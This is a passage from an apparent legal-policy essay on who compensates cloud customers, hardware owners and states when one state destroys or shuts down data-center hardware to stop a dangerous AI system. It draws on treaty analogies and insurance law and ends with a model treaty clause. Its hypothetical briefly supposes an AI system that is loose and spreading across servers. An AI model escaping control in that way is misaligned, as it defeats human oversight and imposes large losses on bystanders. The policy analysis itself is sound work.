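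English law is stricter about compensating for interruptions caused by carelessness. In *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973), a contractor digging up a road cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the profit on that metal. The court refused another £1,767 for four batches the factory could not make while the power was off.

By the same logic, State A would pay a customer for damaged data and for the loss of business that depended on it, but not for a mere interruption. International tribunals do not have to follow this rule, and State A would have acted deliberately, not carelessly. The rule could still be a fair compromise for the excused period, when full compensation is hardest to justify, but it would be too generous to State A for the late period.

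Customers also have to prove that the takedown caused their outage. After the 2026 strikes, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank blamed a regional IT disruption for the failure of its app and did not mention AWS, according to The Stack. A company that wants compensation later should record which of its systems ran on the affected machines, even if it prefers not to tell the public.

### What customers must do to limit their losses

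In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice accepted that a claimant cannot recover losses it could have avoided by taking the necessary measures. Suppose the retailer could have moved to another provider by the end of day 3 for $50,000. Its claim is then $80,000 ($30,000 in profit lost over three days plus $50,000 for the move), even if it waited and lost $400,000.

Careem did roughly this in March 2026. It moved to servers elsewhere overnight and was soon back online. But a tribunal should judge customers by what they knew at the time, and official advice can change quickly. Red Hat, a software company whose products run on AWS, kept a public log of the disruption, *AWS Outage* (2026). On March 1 it advised its customers to move their work to another zone in the Emirates. By the next afternoon a second zone had failed, and about four hours later Red Hat told them to restore from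 remote backups in another region, ideally in Europe. A customer that had followed the earlier advice may have had to move twice, and denying it the cost of the first move would be unfair.

Christian points out that many banks, hospitals and government agencies could not move their data abroad after the strikes because the law required them to keep it inside the country, so they had to wait. A customer that obeys such a law has not failed to limit its loss. If State B made the law, State A could argue that State B should have suspended it during the emergency, but that argument could support reducing only State B's claims, not those of State C or D.

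Companies that rent large numbers of accelerators may also be unable to find replacements. The head of an AWS partner company told Haranas in September 2026 that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is. If the only available machines cost twice as much, State A should pay the reasonable extra cost, because waiting for cheaper ones would lengthen the shutdown and increase the claim.

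### Restoring data, re-creating it or doing without

Restoring erased files from a backup is usually the cheapest remedy. The customer's loss is then the staff time, the transfer charges and any work done since the last backup. If the last backup was at midnight and the shutdown came at noon, the customer has to redo twelve hours of work.

If there is no backup, the customer may be able to re-create the files from paper forms, emails or copies that its business partners hold. Suppose the customer in State D lost 40,000 order records. Re-creating them costs $5 per record and takes three months, during which the customer loses $90,000 in profit. Its total loss is $290,000.

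Re-creating the records makes no sense if they are worth less than the cost of doing so. If the company would lose only $250,000 by giving them up, a tribunal should award $250,000. The company should not receive both the cost of re-creating its records and the profit it would have lost if they were gone permanently. These awards assume that State A owes compensation, which is uncertain because it erased the records during the excused period.

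State A would also ask why there was only one copy of the records. The duty to limit a loss begins after the harm, so it does not cover a customer's earlier failure to make a backup. Article 39, on negligence, is the better rule, and it applies more easily to a company that kept its only records on one machine than to a careless host state. The deduction should depend on what a backup would have cost and how important the records were.

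### Two fires that destroyed backups

Customers who pay for a backup can still lose all their data. On March 10, 2021, a fire in Strasbourg destroyed one data center of the French cloud company OVHcloud and damaged another. The internet monitoring firm Netcraft counted about 3.6 million websites offline. The makers of the online game *Rust* permanently lost the data on their European servers there.

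Bati Courtage, a French construction broker, had bought an automatic backup service from OVHcloud. OVHcloud had promised in the contract to keep the backups physically isolated from the server, but it stored them in the same building, and both burned. In January 2023 the commercial court in Lille ordered OVHcloud to pay about €100,000 and refused to apply a contract clause that limited the company's liability. In March the court awarded about €150,000 to another customer, Bluepad, in a similar case.

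These were claims for breach of contract, and State A would have promised the customers nothing. The cases are more useful for deciding whether a customer was negligent. A customer that had paid for a separate backup took reasonable care of its data, even though the backup turned out to be in the wrong place. The same should be true of a company that spread its copies over several zones in Bahrain and lost them all in 2026.

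Governments can leave even very large stores of data without an outside backup. On September 26, 2025, lithium-ion batteries caught fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon, and 709 public systems went down. The fire destroyed G-Drive, a storage service where about 125,000 officials kept their work files. It held 858 terabytes, and the government had no outside copy because it considered the system too large to back up. In October the cabinet approved roughly 150 billion won (about $105 million) for the recovery, and by early November staff had restored about 95% of the 709 systems.

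That sum is the cost of repairing the systems and does not include the value of the lost files. The volume of lost data, about seven gigabytes per official, is not much help in estimating that value, since much of it may have been old drafts, while a small database of land titles could be worth far more. A better estimate would start from the hours officials needed to reconstruct the documents they still used.

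### Records that nobody would buy

The International Court of Justice has awarded money for things without a market price. In 2018 it awarded Costa Rica about $379,000 because Nicaragua had dug channels through a Costa Rican wetland, felling trees and damaging habitat. The total included $120,000 for lost environmental goods and services, which the Court valued as a whole because it could not calculate the loss exactly. A tribunal could value the loss of a research archive or a court's case files in the same way, at least after an unexcused breach.

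Losing government records also creates costs that a tribunal can measure. If an agency loses its register of business licenses, it has to pay staff to process applications by hand and ask companies to send their documents again. The companies bear a cost too, which is easy to overlook because it is small for each one.

Lost personal files are harder to value because the harm is mostly emotional. Family photographs may matter more to their owner than any business record. Article 27(b) refers only to material loss, so it probably does not cover emotional harm. Full reparation after an unexcused breach includes moral damage, but proving it for thousands of cloud customers would be laborious. A small fixed payment to each person would be more practical.

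### Model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which developers store as large files. Because these files are cheap to copy, a developer that still has another copy has lost little more than the cost of transferring it, however much the model is worth. If anyone can download the weights for free, the loss is close to zero.

If the takedown erased the only copy of a model, the obvious measure of the loss is the cost of training it again. A run that used 4,000 accelerators for 50 days would cost $12 million at $60 per accelerator per day, plus staff. That figure may be too high, because developers keep finding cheaper ways to train a model of the same quality. For an unfinished run, the developer should claim only the cost of the work done since the last surviving copy.

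State A can reasonably refuse to pay for the weights of the dangerous system, since the takedown was meant to stop that system. The developer of an unrelated model has a stronger claim. If State A seized the developer's disks and later returned them, the claim is different, because the files are intact but State A may have kept a copy, and much of a private model's value comes from competitors not having it. In that case, verified deletion of any copies would be worth more to the developer than a payment based on training costs.

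### Whether data is property

International law has not settled whether data is property. States have mostly discussed a related question, which is whether data counts as a civilian "object" protected by the law of armed conflict. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports that most of its experts thought data is not an object, because it is intangible. Israel agrees, while Norway treats data as an object.

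National laws do not settle the matter either. In 2014 the English Court of Appeal ruled that a company could not keep a publisher's subscriber database as security for an unpaid bill, because a database cannot be possessed in the way goods can. A 2025 British statute allows for new kinds of digital property, but lawmakers had crypto-tokens in mind more than ordinary files.

Whether lost data counts as property has little effect on the amount of a claim. "Material loss" and "financially assessable damage" do not require property, and a company that spends $200,000 re-creating records has lost that money even if the records are not property. The question matters more for showing that State A broke a duty. If State D relies on the customary rule that protects foreigners' property, State A will reply that it took no property from the customer.

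State D could answer that erasing a file alters the disk, which is certainly property. But the disk belongs to the operator or to whoever leases the equipment to the operator. The customer only rented space on it, so State D would still have to show that the customer had lost something of its own.

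## Agreeing on compensation before an emergency

State A has little reason to pay quickly once a takedown has ended the danger. Terms are easier to agree beforehand, when few states know whether they will be the acting state, the host state or a bystander, although a state with strong cyber forces can make a good guess. The United Nations commentary leaves the state that pleads an emergency to agree with the affected states on the "possibility and extent of compensation". States can reach that agreement before an emergency. The commentary also says that states may set the consequences of a breach "in such terms as to exclude other consequences". A treaty on takedowns could therefore replace the uncertain general rules between the states that join it.

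States can agree in advance whether an excused takedown requires payment, what a used accelerator is worth, who decides claims, and how quickly. They cannot settle in advance facts such as which machines were running the dangerous system and on which day the danger ended.

### What a state can give up

Under Article 45 of the ILC Articles, a state cannot pursue a claim that it has validly waived. State B could agree to a fixed or capped payment for its own servers, or give up payment altogether. It could also promise not to take up the claims of companies incorporated there. It could not authorize aggression in exchange for any payment, because the ban on it is a peremptory norm.

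A government that waives its companies' claims may face legal challenges from them at home. In 1981 the United States suspended American companies' lawsuits against Iran as part of the hostage settlement. The US Supreme Court upheld this in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, partly because the companies could take their claims to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal instead. A waiver is therefore more likely to survive a challenge if it leaves the companies another way to seek compensation.

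An agreement between States A and B does not limit the claims of States C and D. Under Article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that is not a party to it (a "third State") without that state's consent. This leaves many potential claims uncovered, because foreign companies operate about half of the data center capacity outside the United States, measured by investment value.

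State B might try to close the gap by licensing a foreign operator's data center only if the operator accepts the agreed prices and promises not to ask its own government for help. Lawyers call such a promise a Calvo clause, after the Argentine jurist Carlos Calvo. A Texas company signed one in a contract to dredge a Mexican port. In 1926 a claims commission held the company to the clause for disputes about the contract, but ruled that it could not stop the United States from taking up a breach of international law. A license would therefore bind the operator, but State C could still bring a claim for such a breach.

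The best solution is for State C to join the agreement. If it will not, State A can still offer the operator the agreed price in return for a release of its claims. State C cannot collect again for a loss that State A has already compensated, so it would have little left to claim.

### Terms that states have agreed in other fields

Governments have agreed in advance who pays for damage when a state boards a suspect ship, hosts a foreign army, or has a satellite crash in another country. These agreements differ mainly in whether a state must pay for harm it had good reason to cause.

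| Arrangement | What triggers payment | Who pays | Cap | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention Convention (1969) | Measures beyond what was reasonably necessary against oil pollution | Coastal state | None | Conciliation, then arbitration |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) | Boarding a ship on suspicions that prove unfounded | Boarding state | None | International court or arbitration, with optional exceptions |
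| Protocol on ships carrying weapons (2005) | Unfounded suspicions, or unlawful or excessive measures | State that caused the harm | None | Remedies that each state must provide; arbitration between states |
| NATO Status of Forces Agreement (1951) | Damage by visiting forces on duty | Host state, which recovers most of it | None for private claims | Host state's authorities and courts |
| Space Liability Convention (1972) | Any damage on the ground | Launching state | None | Negotiation, then a claims commission |
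| Oil pollution funds | Oil spilled from a tanker | Shipowner, then a fund paid for by oil importers | About $280 million, or $1 billion in some countries | The fund, then national courts |
| UN peacekeeping rules (1998) | Damage by peacekeepers, unless operationally necessary | United Nations | $50,000 for an injury or death | The UN's own review boards |

The Intervention Convention deals with an emergency much like a takedown. In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, and the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. States then agreed, in the convention, on when a coastal country may act against a foreign ship. The preamble states that "measures of an exceptional character" may be necessary on the high seas (Tractatenblad, *International Convention relating to intervention on the high seas*, 1970). A coastal state that goes beyond what the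 convention permits must pay for the damage that results, according to *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*, a summary by the IMO, the UN's shipping agency.

A coastal state that damages a ship while responding to an oil leak owes no compensation if it does only what is necessary. Under that rule, State A would owe nothing for the 3,000 accelerators that had not been running the dangerous system, because the example case assumes it could not have spared them. The rule makes more sense for tankers, since the damaged ship is usually the one leaking oil. The accelerators were never the source of the danger, so their owner could reasonably reject the same terms.

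Under the law of the sea, a state can owe compensation even if it had good reason to act. Article 110 of the 1982 convention lets a warship board a foreign vessel on reasonable suspicion of piracy and a few other offenses. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship receives compensation for any loss. An equivalent rule for takedowns would require full compensation whenever the system turned out to be harmless, however convincing the evidence had looked.

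Rules on ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction combine the two tests. Under a 2005 protocol to the main convention on maritime terrorism, a state must pay if its suspicions were unfounded, or if its measures were unlawful or excessive in light of the information available. The United States has separate boarding agreements with Liberia, Panama and other countries where many ships are registered. The Liberian agreement lets the United States board a suspect ship if Liberia does not answer within two hours of acknowledging the request. A similar term for data centers would let State A rely on State B's consent instead of pleading necessity, at least in a dispute with State B.

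The NATO agreement is the most convenient for people who suffer damage. If a visiting tank flattens a resident's fence, the resident claims compensation from the host government, which handles the claim as if its own army had caused the damage. If the visiting state alone was responsible, it reimburses 75% and the host bears 25%. Under this split, State A would pay $63 million of the $84 million for bystanders' accelerators, and State B would pay $21 million. The 25% share gives the host a reason not to overpay claims. However, a NATO host invited the visiting forces and benefits from their presence, whereas State B may not have wanted the takedown at all.

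The space convention has the strictest rule, but its main test shows that a strict rule may not secure full payment. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. The search and clean-up cost about 14 million Canadian dollars. Canada claimed about 6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid 3 million without admitting liability.

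The convention did not require Canada to prove fault and set no cap on compensation, yet Canada waited three years and received half of what it claimed. The convention defines damage as personal injury or harm to property, which left it open to dispute whether clean-up costs were covered. A claims commission's decision would have been binding only if both countries had agreed to be bound by it. A treaty on takedowns would need to list downtime and lost data expressly as damage, and include a forum that can make binding decisions.

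The oil pollution treaties come closest to protecting the owners of the 3,000 accelerators. A tanker's owner is liable without proof of fault, up to a limit based on the ship's size, and must carry insurance. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay into a fund that covers losses above that limit. The treaties count further damage caused by preventive measures as pollution damage, so if a response crew wrecks a fishing boat while containing a spill, the boat's owner can claim from the shipowner and the fund. Under a similar treaty for AI, the AI industry would pay for the bystanders' accelerators that State A destroyed.

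A cap on total compensation can delay payments even when a scheme is well funded. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the compensation fund's managers expected claims far above the limit and at first paid only 15% of each established loss. They could not pay more until they knew how many claimants would share the money.

The peacekeeping rules favor the acting side most. The UN General Assembly accepted in 1998 that the UN need not pay for property damage caused by operational necessity. This exemption applies only if the commander believes in good faith that the action is necessary, has little or no time for a less destructive option, follows an operational plan and keeps the damage proportionate. State A could make the same argument about every bystander's accelerator. But peacekeepers normally operate with the host government's agreement and for its country's benefit. The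 UN also decides claims against itself, an arrangement State B should not accept from another government.

### What AI agreements and proposals provide

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues permits states to destroy AI hardware but does not require them to compensate its owners. Under Article XII, states are to minimize harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". If the Executive Council finds that an operation was unnecessary or disproportionate, it can use Article XI to require more monitoring, make the acting state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend action against that state. None of these measures provides compensation to the owners of destroyed hardware. The Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

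Coalition members would agree not to answer a measured operation with reprisals or sanctions, and not to treat it as aggression. An affected member could still request compensation, since doing so is none of these. But the acting state would reply that it owed nothing because the treaty had authorized the operation. A sentence in the treaty stating who bears the loss would prevent that dispute.

The draft does discuss money elsewhere, in its plan to move AI chips into monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays appropriate compensation. They suggest that governments could buy chips outright, offer cheap electricity to owners who keep them in monitored buildings, or pay a reduced price for broken ones. An owner might therefore be paid for handing over a broken chip but would have no right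 under the treaty to payment for a working chip that a foreign state had bombed. The *Summary*, a short account of the draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions the review of military and cyber operations but not compensation.

The draft contains much of what a payment scheme would need. Each state would keep a register of its larger clusters and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the type, number and location of the chips and, where available, their serial numbers. After a takedown, it would provide a record of what had been in the building that did not depend on the owner's word. The Executive Council's members would finance the coalition's regular budget, and a compensation fund could draw on the same contributions. However, the draft permits operations against states outside the coalition, and any compensation terms it included could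 not bind those states.

Two political initiatives from late 2026 leave compensation unsettled. In the White House accord of September 29, six AI companies promised internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. None of the four measures concerns compensation, but audit reports could help State A recover money from a developer if they showed that the developer had known about a fault and failed to fix it.

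Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to promote a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) presents human control of AI systems as the compact's core principle. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), the compact would also call for incident reporting and independent safety checks. The announced elements do not include compensation, but the text is still only a proposal, and the G20 includes many of the countries that a payment scheme would need. Prompt incident reports would also help establish when State B learned of a danger.

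### What contracts and insurance can settle

Companies can divide some of the loss among themselves without waiting for governments. Force majeure clauses, which excuse a cloud provider for events beyond its control, do not always exempt it from giving refunds. Tech Policy Press concludes from the Dubai flight rulings that a contract may dissolve when military intervention makes performance impossible. The provider would then have to bear its own costs and refund the customer in full, unless the contract expressly shifted that risk.

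A contract should mention takedowns explicitly. It can set the day when fees stop, the day when the customer may leave without penalty, and who pays to move the data. It can also require the operator to preserve its logs and share them with customers who want to claim against State A.

Larger service credits would help customers only a little. If the operator gave the online retailer in the earlier example credits worth three times its daily fee, the retailer would receive about $1,000 a day, or a tenth of its lost profit. Few operators could afford to insure their customers' whole businesses, so the retailer would need its own insurance policy.

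Ordinary insurance policies may not pay. According to Tech Policy Press, commercial property and business-interruption insurance often excludes acts of war, and special war-risk policies are complex and often disputed. Whether an exclusion covers a state's cyber operation depends on its wording. After the 2017 NotPetya malware attack, which several governments attributed to Russia, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court refused to apply an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action", holding that it required military action and did not cover a cyberattack delivered through a civilian company's accounting software.

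Insurers have since written clearer exclusions. Since March 2023, the Lloyd's insurance market in London has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude, at a minimum, state-backed attacks that seriously impair another state's security or ability to function. Some insurers go further. One model clause from the market's trade association excludes any loss from a "cyber operation", which it defines broadly enough to include a state's use of computers to disrupt systems in another state. That definition covers a remote takedown, even one intended to protect the public.

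Many American property policies also exclude losses from a government ordering property seized or destroyed. A common policy form makes an exception for property that the authorities destroy to stop a fire from spreading. Insurers could write a similar exception for machines that a state destroys to stop an AI system from spreading, but a court might not read the fire exception to cover those machines.

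An owner could hold several policies and collect on none. The property insurer may exclude the takedown as a government act, and the cyber insurer as a state-backed attack. Political-risk insurance usually covers seizures by the host government, but State A is a foreign government. Owners should ask their insurers to confirm in writing that a takedown is covered. That cover might be cheaper if governments agreed on a scale of payments between them, because insurers could then estimate how much they would recover.

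### A model clause

A workable treaty clause could borrow from several of these arrangements. The figures below are invented, like those in the example case, and States A, B, C and D are all assumed to have joined the treaty.

State A pays if it carries out a takedown, whether or not a tribunal has ruled on its plea of necessity. By paying, it makes no admission about Article 27(b). The payment covers bystanders' machines, downtime and lost data. For machines that were running the dangerous system, the owner receives a quarter of their value if the operator reported the system within 24 hours of discovering it, and nothing otherwise. This gives operators a reason to report early.

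The normal scale does not apply in two situations. If the suspicion of danger proves unfounded, State A pays for every destroyed machine, just as a navy compensates an innocent ship it has boarded. If a tribunal rejects the plea or finds that State A did more than was necessary, State A owes full reparation for the unexcused harm, minus what it has already paid.

The parties agree in advance to value accelerators at depreciated cost over a five-year life, which is $28,000 each in the example case. They compare this scale with resale prices every year, because a scale that suits one generation of chips may be badly wrong for the next. The agreed loss for each undamaged machine is $40 a day, after allowing for idle time and running costs, and State A pays half of that during the excused period. Customers receive the proven cost of lost data, less a fixed 25% if they kept no backup.

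State A makes an interim payment of half the agreed value of the bystanders' destroyed machines within 30 days of receiving the machines' serial numbers. In the example case, that is $42 million. The owners can order replacements while the governments argue about the rest.

Total payments for the excused period are capped at $150 million. If claims total more than that, every claimant takes the same percentage cut. The cap does not apply to the late period, to a false alarm or to unnecessary damage, because otherwise State A would owe at most $150 million however much harm it did.

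*Late-period rate.* For each undamaged machine, State A pays $60 a day for the first 14 late days and $90 a day after that. The operator keeps enough to cover its proven loss, and the rest goes to customers. General international law does not add a penalty to compensation, but states can agree to a rising rate. The rate should never be lower than the actual loss. If it were, State A could keep the servers shut down for less than it would cost to rent them.

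A standing claims panel has one member chosen by State A, one chosen by State B, and a chair from a list that all the parties approved earlier. It can send engineers to the site at once. It decides within a week whether the danger has ended, and within 90 days what each claimant should receive. Claims commissions that governments created after a dispute have often needed years to begin work.

Each party makes AI developers on its territory liable without proof of fault and requires them to carry insurance, as the oil pollution treaties do for shipowners. Whoever pays the owners can then recover the money from the developer, except for losses during the delay that State A caused.

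State A pays all of the late-period charge and a third of the excused loss. A common fund pays the other two thirds. Data center operators finance the fund through a levy of $10 a year per accelerator. If the parties' territories contained 5 million accelerators, the levy would raise $50 million a year, and two years of payments would cover the fund's share of one capped event.

| Payment in the example case | Calculation | Amount |
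|---|---|---|
| Bystanders' destroyed machines | 3,000 × $28,000 | $84 million |
| Undamaged machines, excused period | 12,000 × 12 days × $20 | $2.9 million |
| Lost records of the customer in State D | $290,000 less 25% | $0.2 million |
| **Excused loss** | | **$87.1 million** |
| Late period, days 13 to 26 | 12,000 × 14 days × $60 | $10.1 million |
| Late period, days 27 to 40 | 12,000 × 14 days × $90 | $15.1 million |
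| **Total** | | **$112.3 million** |

State A would pay about $54 million of this and the fund about $58 million. If the operator had reported the system in time, the owner of the other 5,000 machines would have received $35 million more, and the excused loss would still have been below the cap. If the alarm had been false, State A would have owed $224 million for the destroyed machines alone.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, considers pooled funds, strict liability and state backing as ways to compensate people harmed by AI across borders. Tran does not discuss takedowns, but distinguishes risks by how complex they are and how quickly someone must respond. Private insurers cope best when they can identify the victims and measure the loss, while nuclear accidents and other catastrophes may need a state as the insurer of last resort. The loss of destroyed accelerators suits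 private insurance quite well, though the danger that prompted their destruction may not.

Tran also questions whether taxpayers should cover the risks of private technology. A levy on operators partly addresses that concern, but it makes careful operators pay for other companies' failures until the fund recovers the money from the developer. Tran declines to propose a specific institution because the obstacles to agreement are so great. This clause faces the same obstacles, and the states most capable of takedowns have the most to lose by signing it.

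### Whether a set price makes takedowns too easy

A fixed price could lead governments to treat a shutdown as an ordinary purchase rather than an exceptional act. In an experiment published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day care centers in Haifa that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw the extra time as something they could buy. Governments may not respond as parents did, but an official who can point to an agreed price may find it easier to defend a weak case for a takedown.

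The opposite worry is that a state facing an unknown bill will wait too long. Suppose a dangerous system is loose in State B's data center and could cause $900 million of harm, a third of it in State A. Acting in time would cost others $87.1 million. Under the general law, State A might have to pay $320 million for the destroyed machines, which is more than the $300 million it would save by acting.

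Under the model clause, State A pays about $29 million of the excused loss, so acting is worth the money to State A if it thinks there is at least a 10% chance of the harm. For all the countries together, the threshold is also about 10%, because $87.1 million is about a tenth of $900 million. The thresholds match because State A's share of the loss equals its share of the benefit. In a real emergency nobody would know these shares precisely, but the parties could agree on a rough fraction beforehand.

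The objection is right if the price is too low. With a cap of $15 million on the excused loss, State A would pay $5 million and could profit from acting when the chance of harm was 2%, while the owners bore most of the damage. The main safeguard is therefore to keep the price close to the real loss. Leaving the price uncertain is a poor safeguard because it also discourages takedowns that nearly everybody would want.

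Compensation must not replace the legal test either. A 10% chance might justify the shutdown on financial grounds, but State A would still have to meet every condition of Article 25, even after paying in full.

A price list cannot deal with sabotage disguised as an emergency shutdown. A government that wanted to set back a rival's AI program might be willing to pay $112 million to do it, because the agreed values compensate the owners for their machines but don't compensate State B for its lost lead. State B must therefore remain free to accept the money for the owners and still argue that the emergency was a pretext. If it succeeds, the cap and the fund's contribution no longer apply, and State A alone owes full reparation.

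The charge for false alarms discourages such pretexts, but it may also make an honest government hesitate. The parties could reduce this deterrent by having the fund pay part of the charge if State A had strong evidence and promptly disclosed it to the claims panel. State A would then have to either disclose its intelligence or pay the full charge.
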